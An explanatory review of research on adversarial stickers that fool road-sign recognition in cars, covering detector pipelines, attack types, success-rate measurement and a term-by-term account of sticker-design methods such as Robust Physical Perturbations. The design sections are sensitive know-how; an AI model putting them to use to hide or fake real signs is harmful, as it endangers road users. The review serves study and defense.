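# Adversarial stickers and patches on road signs: do they threaten real vehicles?

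## How a car reads a road sign and how a sticker can interfere

Adversarial stickers are printed patterns that cause image-recognition software to misread or miss a road sign that a person can still read easily. Researchers have made them since 2017, mostly for stop signs, and have used them to cause errors in a range of vision models, both indoors and outdoors. These errors may not endanger vehicles in traffic, because there are several steps between the camera and the brakes, and an error can be stopped at any of them. In many cars, recognizing a sign only displays an icon on the dashboard.

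The stickers are meant to interfere with traffic sign recognition, a vehicle's camera function that finds and reads road signs. This function is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found it in at least thirteen.

### From the camera to the brakes

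As a car drives towards a stop sign at 30 mph, a camera behind the windshield records perhaps 20 pictures, or frames, a second, so the car moves about 70 centimeters between frames. At first the sign covers only a few pixels. As the car gets closer, the sign grows and drifts towards the edge of the picture, because it stands at the roadside.

Each frame goes to a detector, a model that finds and names the objects in a scene. Modern detectors are neural networks, programs that get their millions of numerical settings from training on labeled pictures. Many sticker experiments use a public detector called YOLO v2. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. The network divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and outputs five candidate boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position, a confidence that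 it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The software multiplies the confidence by the highest of those probabilities, discards boxes that score below a threshold, and removes duplicates. If the network has detected a stop sign correctly, one box labeled "stop sign" remains for it.

A classifier only names the object in a picture that has already been cropped. Sign-reading software often uses a detector to locate the sign and then a classifier to decide which sign it is. According to a 2023 survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, most research on these attacks has dealt with only the classifier.

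A car rarely acts on a single frame. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a single object, predicts where that object should appear next, and can keep track of it through a few frames in which the detector misses it. A planner uses the tracked sign and the car's speed to choose a stopping point, and a controller applies the brakes to follow the plan. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, assembled such a chain in a driving simulator, with a planner from Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They estimated that a car traveling at 30 mph needs around 15 meters to brake. If the detector can pick up the sign from 45 meters away, the car has a little over two seconds, or about 45 frames, to register it before it must brake. Once the car slows down, its camera records different images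 than it would have at constant speed. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, which recorded video cannot provide.

Driver-assistance systems mostly just display the sign and leave the braking to the driver. A driver who can see the stop sign loses little when the icon fails to light up, unless he or she has come to rely on it. A driverless vehicle has no human to catch the error. Some cars fall in between, and Wang and colleagues give Tesla as an example of a maker whose system tries to react to signs by itself. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, cannot make up for a misread sign, because sign reading depends on the camera picture alone.

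### Why a computed pattern works when random marks do not

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made networks mislabel digital pictures through changes too small for the eye to notice. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. In one setting, the classifier correctly named 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered pictures and 36.4% of those of altered ones. Printing and photographing often destroyed fainter patterns, and undid up to 90% of the errors caused by one method.

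Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter because their effects add up. To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers, one for each color in each pixel. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a cutoff. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε can raise every number that has a positive weight by that amount and lower every number that has a negative one by the same amount. All the changes then push the total the same way, and it moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is how many numbers the picture contains.

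Random changes of the same size raise the total about as often as they lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about ε × *m* × √*n*. For a color picture of 200 by 200 pixels, *n* is 120,000, so the computed change moves the total roughly 350 times as far as the random one, although both look like the same faint grain to a person.

Measurements agree with this. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) found that, even for advanced networks, random noise typically has to be stronger than a worst-case change to cause an error, by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown such a gap with handwritten digits. A network could still read 51% of the digits under random noise that left them barely legible, but computed changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced that to zero.

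A real network is more complicated than one weighted sum. Goodfellow's argument assumes that a network behaves like a simple sum near any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found the opposite. The original and altered pictures lay in different linear regions, and the network's behavior bent more sharply in the attacker's direction than in a random one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, lists several rival explanations and calls the question open. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is typical of the main family of image networks. The sum is still a good illustration of why a search beats chance, but it is not a settled theory.

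If a network's settings are public, standard software can calculate how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would change the output. An attacker changes the pixels accordingly, recalculates, and repeats.

A sticker can change only a few of the pixels in a scene, so it changes them a great deal. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers part of an object and is computed to cause an error; a sticker is a small patch. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues placed a patch on a table beside a banana, and a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. To compute the patch, they pasted trial versions into many pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, each time adjusting the colors to raise the average score for "toaster". As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster at the same sizes. It was much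 less effective than the computed patch, so the effect doesn't come only from adding a conspicuous object.

### Hiding, appearing and misclassification attacks

On the road an attacker can aim for different errors, and they differ in difficulty and in consequences.

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, so a car could drive through a junction where it should stop. Eykholt and colleagues put computed stickers on a stop sign, and in outdoor tests YOLO v2 failed to report the sign in 63.5% of video frames. Hiding a sign is difficult because the detector reports it if any one of the 1,805 boxes has a high enough score for "stop sign". The team's program therefore repeatedly adjusted the stickers to lower the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the grid, for signs at many sizes and positions.

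An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there, such as a stop sign where there is only a patterned poster on a wall. The danger is sudden braking. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses the terms "hiding attack" and "appearing attack". Its appearing attack nests two patterns in one design, one effective at long range and the other close up.

In a misclassification attack, the system finds the sign but reads it as another. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a classifier labeled a stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 45". Misclassification is the natural attack to try against a classifier, which always returns some label for whatever crop it receives. Success against a classifier may not carry over to a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by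 physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognized the altered stop signs from that work. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and it does so imprecisely, so the pattern ends up shifted and rescaled. Within a year, however, the hiding attack fooled YOLO v2.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the pattern with full knowledge of the target model. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker does not know the target model, so they compute the pattern on a public surrogate model and rely on the pattern also working on the target.

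Eykholt and colleagues designed a stop-sign poster to fool one detector, YOLO v2, and then also tested it on Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design it. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of frames and Faster R-CNN missed it in 40.2%. Indoors, both missed it in about 86% of frames, so an indoor test can overstate how well an attack transfers to another detector outdoors.

Transfer has been unreliable since the earliest experiments. When Szegedy and colleagues computed altered digits on one small network and gave them to another, the second network misread between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair of networks. Transfer still matters because carmakers do not publish their models, and Wang and colleagues regard it as the most realistic kind of attack on cars on sale. Some authors use "black-box" differently. For Wiyatno and colleagues, it means that an attacker can observe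 the target's outputs and so improve a pattern by trial and error, which is not possible in a pure transfer attack.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack works. Everything depends on what a trial is.

If the trials are photographs, 80% success means that 80 of every 100 pictures, taken from positions the experimenter chose, produced the error. Including more pictures from far away or from a steep angle could change the success rate for the same sticker.

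If success is measured per video frame, a hiding attack with 80% success spoils 36 of the 45 frames in which the car at 30 mph has to register the stop sign, leaving nine good ones. Nine good frames in a row at 25 meters may be enough for the tracker to register the sign and the car to stop, but the car may not stop if those frames are scattered or come in the last few meters. Zhao and colleagues therefore require a practical attack to work in most frames, if not all.

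Some production cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, which further widens the gap between an attack's success rate per frame and its success rate per drive. Wang and colleagues model this by dividing the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the system to register a sign. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *x*, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all of them, works with probability *x*^*m*. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one, so it works with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. With an 80% chance per stretch and five stretches, the hiding attack works on 33% of drives and the appearing attack on more than 99.9%. The formula treats the stretches as independent, which is not quite true, since a sticker that fails at 20 meters will often fail at 18, but the direction of the effect is right. The effect is larger in the extreme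 case, where a pattern never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. That pattern succeeds in 50% of frames, but on 0% of drives as a hiding attack and 100% as an appearing one.

If the trials are drives, 80% means that the whole system failed on eight out of ten approaches, either by showing the wrong display or by not stopping. This is the figure that bears on safety, but it is also the hardest to collect, so the samples are small. Wang and colleagues made three drives for each combination of car, sign and sticker. An attack that works on 80% of drives has about a 50% chance of succeeding on all three, in which case it would be reported as 100%.

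Detectors miss clean signs too, which can make an attack look more successful than it is. In the simulator study, Wang and colleagues report a 71.2% success rate for one sticker attack on YOLO v2, measured as the average share of missed frames over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 meters. But in their measurements, YOLO v2 never detected the untouched stop sign beyond 20 meters, and averaging its misses for that sign over the same nine bands gives 66%. Almost all of the apparent success therefore came from the detector's inability to pick out a distant sign, with or without a sticker.

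## Four views of how much the stickers matter

Researchers disagree about how much adversarial stickers on road signs matter. Some see a practical danger. Others expect the pattern to stop working as a moving car's view of the sign changes. A third group thinks the danger depends entirely on how the rest of the vehicle handles a misread frame. Skeptics doubt that anyone who wanted to cause a crash would bother with a computed sticker.

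### The stickers are a practical danger

Eykholt and colleagues, whose stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, begin by arguing that anyone can walk up to a sign at a public junction, including an attacker with no way into a car's computer. A car that reads signs may rely on that sign for decisions that affect safety.

The team accepts that real-world conditions make many sticker patterns fail. The camera's distance and angle change all the time, light and weather vary, dirt collects on the lens or the sign, and printers reproduce colors imperfectly. But an attacker can account for variation when computing the pattern, by trying each version on pictures of the sign taken from different positions and in different light.

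A pattern that a camera can detect from the street is also visible to people, so the team shaped its stickers like graffiti, which people expect to see on signs and ignore. By this reasoning, the attack can be in plain view as long as nobody thinks to remove it.

The remaining premise is that the attacker has full knowledge of the model the car uses to recognize signs, which makes this a white-box attack. The team chose it because an attacker could obtain a close copy of the model by reverse engineering, and because people who design defenses need to know what the strongest attacker can do. The paper concludes that defenses should not rely on physical noise for protection.

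One pattern that works despite the noise is enough to support that conclusion, which is much weaker than a prediction that cars will run stop signs. The team also makes the stronger claim that an attack with high success rates in both stationary and drive-by tests is likely to work in the conditions that cars commonly meet. This claim has less support, because the researchers trained both target classifiers themselves, cropped the sign out of each picture by hand in the main tests, and left attacks on unknown models as an open question. The premise about reverse engineering is also doubtful, since Wang and colleagues write in their paper on commercial cars that there is so far no effective general way to reverse-engineer such systems.

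### The changing view defeats the attack

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same variation. A camera has a fixed resolution, so the pattern on a sign covers more pixels as the car gets closer. Fine detail that misleads a network at close range blurs away at a distance, while a coarse pattern may work better from farther off. Each pattern therefore works best within a certain range of distances, and an approaching car passes through that range. The team suspected that angle has a similar effect but tested this only briefly.

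Their other premise is that a car does not have to act on any single frame. They propose a rolling majority vote, in which the software uses the most common reading from the latest frames. They say the patterns are weakest at long range, so the vote would begin with a run of correct readings when the detector first picked up the sign, and a few later errors would not overturn it. The car would make the right decision most of the time.

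Voting is good at removing random errors, but the same paper observes that the effects of an attack are quite consistent, while a detector's ordinary mistakes are fairly random. If a pattern makes the detector fail in most of the frames in the stretch of road that matters, the majority vote will be wrong. The argument therefore holds only if patterns have a narrow working range, and the evidence for that came from patterns that nobody had designed to have a wide one. The team computed them on single digital images, using methods that ignore distance, and then checked whether they survived printing and a change of viewpoint.

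Lu and colleagues are more careful in the text than in the title. They limit their conclusion to existing methods and their own data, and say only that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances". They also ask whether anyone can construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. If nobody can, they think there is a good chance that adversarial examples will prove to be a curiosity. Eykholt and colleagues present their stickers as working under most viewing conditions, at least against classifiers, and set Lu's result aside because it concerns detectors.

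### It depends on the whole vehicle

An attack succeeds at the model level if it causes an error in the vision model's output, and at the system level if the vehicle then displays the wrong information or drives incorrectly. In their simulator study, Wang and colleagues point out that attack papers had measured model-level success while citing crashes and traffic violations as their motive. Engineers who work on computer-controlled machines have long known that an error in one component need not change what the machine does.

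The earlier attacks that Wang's team tried in simulation misled detectors in many frames but never made the car run the stop sign. This supports Lu's expectation for those attacks, since the detector still picked up the sign early enough and the tracker kept tracking it. Wang's team traced the failures to two flaws in the attackers' designs. The attackers had computed their patterns for a mix of sign sizes that did not match what a camera records on a real approach, and they had ignored the vehicle's speed and braking distance. They therefore made no special effort to hide the sign on the stretch of road where hiding it matters most. When Wang's team corrected both flaws, the redesigned attack did cause violations in the simulator, so the failure of earlier stickers is weak evidence that later ones will fail.

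In their later paper, Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on commercially available cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most combinations of car, sign and attack had no effect. This time the failures were due in large part to the cars, many of which keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, as described above. Attackers cannot remove this sign memory, although they can correct a badly designed pattern.

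On this view, whether the stickers work depends on the car, the sign and the kind of attack. One testable consequence is that, for cars with sign memory, success rates per frame should overstate the danger of hiding attacks and understate the danger of appearing attacks. The drawback is that each new vehicle needs its own test, because the answer depends on software that outsiders cannot inspect.

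### Attackers have easier means

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues start from the attacker's aims. They treat the threat model, a security researcher's description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, as the rules of a game between attacker and defender. They argue that if the attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing any error in the machine-learning model, the game probably leaves out something important about security.

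They apply this to the stop sign. Suppose someone wants self-driving cars to crash at a certain junction. Computing a good pattern takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not work on the model in the car. The same person could instead knock the sign over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over works against every sign reader, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

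They also argue that designers have to make a self-driving car safe even when road signs are unreliable for ordinary reasons. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, detectors miss some signs that nobody has touched, and some T-shirts have road signs printed on them. If the designers succeed, hiding a sign achieves little, and if they fail, the car is dangerous even without an attacker.

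Most of the paper is about defenses against changes too small for a person to notice, and it acknowledges that the stop-sign stickers are far from subtle. Its case against the stickers compares the effort that different attacks take, and that comparison is incomplete. The paper grants, in discussing subtle attacks in general, that a less noticeable one may last longer and be easier to deny. A fallen stop sign is obvious to drivers and road crews, while stickers that pass for graffiti could stay up much longer. The stickers would also affect only vehicles that read signs by camera, which might suit an attacker who wanted to single those vehicles out. The argument about missing signs also does not cover appearing attacks very well, since a car that copes with a missing stop sign may still brake for a false one. However, an attacker again has an easy alternative and could put up an ordinary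 stop sign.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, recorded his partial disagreement in the paper. The main text suggests that a model which makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the share is mostly irrelevant, and that for security it matters more whether an error is easy to find, whether the attacker can repeat it, and whether many models share it. By that standard, a sticker that works reliably on several models is more serious than a detector's ordinary rate of missed signs.

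*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by academics and security practitioners at companies including Meta, makes a general version of the skeptical case that is not about roads. The gradients are the pixel-by-pixel calculations, described above, that an attacker uses to improve a pattern. The paper's premises are that a model is only one component of a larger system, that most attackers cannot inspect the model and some cannot even query it, and that attackers choose the easiest method that works.

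Their examples come from spam and phishing. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behavior, fake accounts and unusual activity before a content classifier becomes the main obstacle. In phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector, they found cropped, blurred and stretched company logos, old tricks that require no gradients. In a contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team sent the fewest queries but took weeks longer than a rival who worked alone. Judged only by queries, as in some research papers, the winning attack would seem to have taken the least effort. They conclude that a threat model should cover the whole system and include the resources each side spends, and they consider it reasonable for companies to deal with common attacks first.

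This applies only partly to road signs. Spammers and phishers want money and work at scale, but sabotaging a stop sign earns nothing, so the motives must differ. Not every system is closed, either. Apruzzese and colleagues list OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, among the systems whose source code is public. They also admit that they could not rule out computed attacks among the pages they examined, because it is extremely difficult to tell such an attack from an educated guess. They write at the end that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet".

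*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) takes a position close to Wang's. It holds that the adversarial examples most often studied are not a significant concern for deployed systems, and recommends treating the problem as one of systems security. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It reviews supposedly real-world attacks and asks whether each would serve the attacker's purpose and whether the defender has a remedy outside machine learning. For stop signs, one such remedy might be a stored map of their locations.

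### Common ground and changes of position

These groups agree on more than their titles suggest. All of them accept that a printed pattern can make a vision model err, and none cites a crash caused by a sticker. Eykholt and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, expected cars to classify a sign by a vote over several frames, so they tested their stickers over a range of distances and angles. The main conclusions could all be true. It may be possible to design a pattern that keeps working as the view changes, although the patterns Lu's team tried in 2017 mostly did not. Most cars on sale may also resist the published attacks, and few people may have a reason to try one.

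Several of the researchers have also changed their views. Lu and colleagues already suspected in 2017 that their attack on the detector was poor, because it put effort into outputs unrelated to stop signs. They proposed targeting only the stop-sign score, and the hiding attack that later fooled YOLO v2 did much the same. Lu also later published attacks on detectors. This fits poorly with the title "NO Need to Worry", but it does not contradict the text, which covered only existing methods.

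Eykholt's team extended its claim from classifiers to detectors. Wang's team found no system-level effect from earlier attacks in simulation, but later found a few attacks that worked reliably on real cars. In his early work, Goodfellow treated tiny changes to digital pictures as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, report that the solutions found so far do not seem to carry over.

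### Five disputed questions

The remaining disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **Does a pattern survive varied conditions?** Eykholt's team says that an attacker can design for changes in distance and angle, while Lu's team found that such changes undo most patterns. Neither settled the matter of light and weather. Eykholt's team did not control the lighting in its tests, and Lu's did not try to represent extreme conditions.

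2. **Does it transfer to unknown systems?** Eykholt's team thought that an attacker might be able to copy a car's model, and that transfer without a copy might also work. Gilmer's doubted that transfer would be dependable, and Wang's found that it rarely worked on the cars they tested.

3. **Does an error in the model change what the vehicle does?** Lu's team relied on voting to contain the errors. Wang's team found that tracking and sign memory can contain them too, but that a redesigned hiding attack can get past a tracker and that sign memory makes an appearing attack easier.

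4. **Do newer models have the same weakness?** The experiments behind these positions used the models of their day, some of them small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. If later models share the weakness, Goodfellow's criterion makes it a serious one. If they do not, the early demonstrations say little about future cars.

5. **Would anyone do it?** Gilmer and Apruzzese expect attackers to take the cheapest route, which for a stop sign means a bag or a hard push. The case for the sticker is that it might go unnoticed for longer and affect only cars that read signs by camera, so its importance depends on whether there are people who want that.

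## How the stop-sign stickers are designed, and whether they survive distance and angle

A sticker that works in one photograph is easy to compute, but making it still work when the car has moved closer and the sign looks three times as large is much harder. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues published the best-known method for this, Robust Physical Perturbations, and much of the later work on stop signs extends or responds to it.

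### Robust Physical Perturbations, term by term

The attacker starts with photographs that show a stop sign from different distances and angles and in different light. The program adds variety by cropping the photographs at random, changing their brightness and distorting their geometry. It then searches for a single pattern, *δ*, that makes the classifier give the same wrong answer for all of them. At each step it calculates a score for the current pattern and adjusts the colors to lower it. The score has three terms:

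average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M* · *δ*)), *y*′) + λ‖*M* · *δ*‖ + NPS

The first term measures how far the classifier's output is from the label the attacker wants. Here *f* is the classifier, *x*ᵢ is one of the pictures, and *y*′ is that label, such as "Speed Limit 45". The loss *J* is smaller when the classifier gives *y*′ a higher probability. *T*ᵢ turns, shifts and resizes the pattern to match the sign in picture *i*, so that it lies on the sign like a real sticker.

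Averaging the loss across distances makes the sticker robust. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the wanted label's probability. With that loss, a pattern that gives "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 99% from 5 feet but only 1% from 40 feet has an average loss of 2.3. A pattern that gives it 60% from both distances has an average loss of 0.5, so the program selects the second pattern, although it is less effective close up.

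*M* is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the picture. Multiplying the pattern by the mask erases the pattern wherever the mask has a zero. This keeps the changes off the trees and buildings behind the sign, which an attacker cannot repaint, and lets the attacker choose the shape of the stickers. One of the team's masks spelled LOVE and HATE. Another produced a few black and white stickers in the style of abstract street art.

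The position of the mask matters because some parts of a sign affect the classifier more than others. To find those parts, the team first let the pattern cover the whole sign and penalized the sum of the changes, which leaves most pixels unchanged and concentrates the changes where the classifier is most sensitive. They then placed the mask over those areas and recomputed the pattern with a penalty on the squares of the changes, which spreads the changes more evenly.

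That penalty is the second term of the score. The number λ sets its weight, so a larger λ gives a fainter pattern.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce. For each color in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from every color on a list of printable ones. The score is the sum of these products. A color on the list is at distance zero from itself, so its product is zero and it adds nothing to the score. When the search ends, the attacker prints the pattern at full size, cuts out the shapes and sticks them on the sign.

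### Expectation over Transformation

At about the same time, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues generalized the idea of averaging over views in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), calling their method Expectation over Transformation. The attacker chooses a range of transformations, such as rotations and changes in size or brightness. At each step, the program applies a random sample of them to the current version of the object and adjusts the object's colors to raise the average log-probability of the label the attacker wants. A second term in the objective keeps the object looking like the original. This procedure produced the patch described above that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster.

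The two methods differ mainly in where the views come from. Expectation over Transformation simulates all of them, while Robust Physical Perturbations also uses photographs of the real sign. Eykholt and colleagues argue that simulation can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues reply that taking and preparing so many photographs may be expensive, or even impossible for some objects. Robust Physical Perturbations also avoids colors that print badly, while Expectation over Transformation varies the colors at random so that the pattern has to work even when the printed colors are inaccurate.

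The main demonstration was a 3D-printed turtle, photographed from 100 viewpoints. A standard classifier called it a rifle in 82 of the pictures, a turtle in two, and something else in the other 16. The classifier also labeled a baseball designed to look like an espresso to it as an espresso in 59 of 100 pictures and as a baseball in ten. It identified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

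The turtle was good evidence that a pattern can survive a change of viewpoint, but it covered a narrow range of distances. The program turned the turtle to any angle but varied the simulated camera distance only from 2.5 to 3 units. A sign grows fifty-fold in the camera's image as a car drives from 250 feet away to 5 feet. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, and that the method doesn't guarantee success outside the range the attacker chose. A pattern meant to work throughout a car's approach to a junction therefore has to be much more conspicuous than one meant for a single photograph.

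### The tests on classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues trained two small classifiers as targets for their attacks. The first, LISA-CNN, covers 17 common American signs and has 91% accuracy on its test images. They trained the second, GTSRB-CNN, on a German dataset in which they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and its test accuracy is 95.7%.

In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Five were at 5 feet, at angles from straight ahead to 60 degrees, and three were at 10 feet. From 25 feet outward, they photographed the sign only from straight ahead. They counted a success only if the classifier classified the untouched sign correctly from the same position and gave the altered one the intended label, which was "Speed Limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "Speed Limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN.

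In the drive-by test, a phone mounted in a car started recording about 250 feet from the sign as the car drove towards it along a straight track at up to 20 mph. The classifier was then run on the sign cropped from every tenth frame.

| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory pictures | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Art-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
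| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | – |
| Art-style stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed in five pictures, all from within 10 feet, and worked in every picture from 15 feet or more. A car 10 feet from a stop sign should already have braked, so these failures are less reassuring than the overall figure suggests. The art-style stickers worked in 100% of the pictures, but some of the margins were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

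The team also tried a fainter pattern that changed only the arrow on a Right Turn sign. The classifier gave the intended label, "Stop", in 11 of 15 pictures, and never with a probability above 52%.

In these tests, one pattern fooled classifiers from many distances and angles, which answers Lu's question for classifiers. The results are less relevant to traffic, because all the laboratory pictures were taken from within 40 feet (about 12 meters). By the estimate given earlier, a car at 30 mph needs around 15 meters to brake, so at that range it could no longer stop in time. The pictures matter more for slow traffic, since a car at 20 mph needs less than half that braking distance. The drive-by videos cover the longer range, but each percentage is an average over the whole approach and doesn't show where the failures occurred.

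Cropping the signs by hand also helped the attack, because it framed them much as they were framed in the pictures used to design the stickers. When the team cropped more loosely and at random, the art-style stickers produced the intended label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They still produced a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and for safety it hardly matters which wrong label replaces "Stop".

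A test on household objects partly answers the objection that the team had trained both classifiers itself. A single sticker made Inception-v3, a widely used public classifier, mistake a microwave for a phone in nine of ten pictures. The lighting in the sign tests ranged from indoor lamps to daylight, but the results cannot show how much the attack's success depended on lighting.

### What detectors still saw

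Lu and colleagues photographed real stop signs from a car window, then altered 100 of the photographs with three standard methods aimed at the detector YOLO. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. Because a sheet of A4 is a little over a quarter as wide as a 30-inch stop sign, these distances correspond to roughly 2 and 5.5 meters from a real one.

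One of the methods had a clear effect at the shorter distance, where YOLO found 65% of the unaltered printed signs but only 29% of the altered ones. At the longer distance it found 28% and 27%, so the pattern had almost no effect. The team also tried patterns computed against a classifier, and these happened to be coarser. One of them worked better from farther away. At 0.5 meters YOLO found 67% of the unaltered signs and 47% of the altered ones, and at 1.5 meters it found 30% and 7%.

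Fine details in a sticker pattern disappear with distance because they cover too few pixels in the camera's image. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view records a 30-inch sign about 250 pixels wide from 5 meters away and about 25 pixels wide from 50 meters. A stripe one-fiftieth as wide as the sign covers about five pixels at 5 meters but only half a pixel at 50 meters, where it blends with the color next to it. If the detector shrinks the image before processing it, as YOLO does, the stripe disappears at an even shorter distance. Broad patches of color remain visible from farther away, which fits the result for the coarser pattern.

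The team then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards them several times with a camera on the windshield. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. On one run it reported a sports ball in two frames and the stop sign in all the others. The team attributed those two errors to low resolution and the detector's ordinary mistakes.

However, the drive was a weak test of what an attacker could do. The camera recorded two frames a second, so at 20 mph a car would move about 4.5 meters between frames and the camera would capture few pictures of the sign. Lu and colleagues explain that the camera was never close enough to resolve the pattern. That explanation applies to fine patterns, and it suggests that coarser ones could work.

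Five months later, three of the four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), tried this themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used frames from 12 of them to compute a pattern. For each frame, their program found the highest stop-sign score that the detector Faster R-CNN gave to any box. It then adjusted the pattern to lower the average of those scores. When the team digitally inserted the resulting patterns into videos the program had not used, Faster R-CNN missed or mislabeled the sign. The patterns also fooled another detector, YOLO.

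The attack worked less well on printed signs. The team made three full-size signs and filmed each while driving past. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, with a much more extreme pattern, went undetected in its video, though the team says poor contrast with the tree behind it may have helped. A tiny change was enough to fool a detector in one digital image, but the team needed a large change to fool it across many views and a still larger one for a printed sign.

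This result partly supports both sides. The sign showed that a printed pattern can make a detector miss a stop sign viewed from a moving car, which the team had not managed in its first paper. But the printed sign looked so little like a stop sign that Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) remarked in *ShapeShifter* that even a person would have trouble seeing it. Lu and colleagues also kept their main objection to the classifier tests, that an attack on a road-sign classifier alone poses no particular threat because a car's camera records whole scenes.

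### Stickers that hide a sign from a detector

Eykholt's team responded to the challenge the same month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which described a video in which YOLO v2 detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. The full paper in 2018 gave the method and the frame counts.

Eykholt and colleagues had to change Robust Physical Perturbations to attack YOLO. They replaced the loss with the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in YOLO's output. They also placed the sign at a random position and angle in each round of the search, because in their first attempts the pattern stopped working as soon as the sign moved. A detector processes the whole scene, so a sign that moves falls into different grid cells.

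The third change was to the size penalty, which had produced speckled patterns that faded with distance, much as Lu's had. The team replaced it with total variation, a penalty on the difference between each pixel and its neighbors. This favors smooth areas of color and increased the range at which the attack worked.

The researchers filmed the sign first covered by a full-size poster, then with rectangular stickers at the top and bottom. They computed both patterns using YOLO v2 and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which stood in for an unknown system. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

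| Pattern and setting | YOLO v2 (known to the attacker) | Faster R-CNN (unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The last figure, 18.9%, applies to an attacker who puts stickers on a real sign without knowing the car's detector. It may overstate the stickers' effect, because the team counted every frame in which the detector missed the sign as a success, without subtracting those in which it would have missed an untouched sign. Faster R-CNN also reported a sign only if its confidence was at least 80%, and a detector with such a strict threshold misses more signs of every kind.

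All the recordings began 30 feet (about 9 meters) from the sign. The team showed that a detector can fail in most frames over that distance, so a majority vote over those frames would also be wrong. The recordings don't cover the stretch from 15 to 45 meters away, where a car at 30 mph would have to detect the sign.

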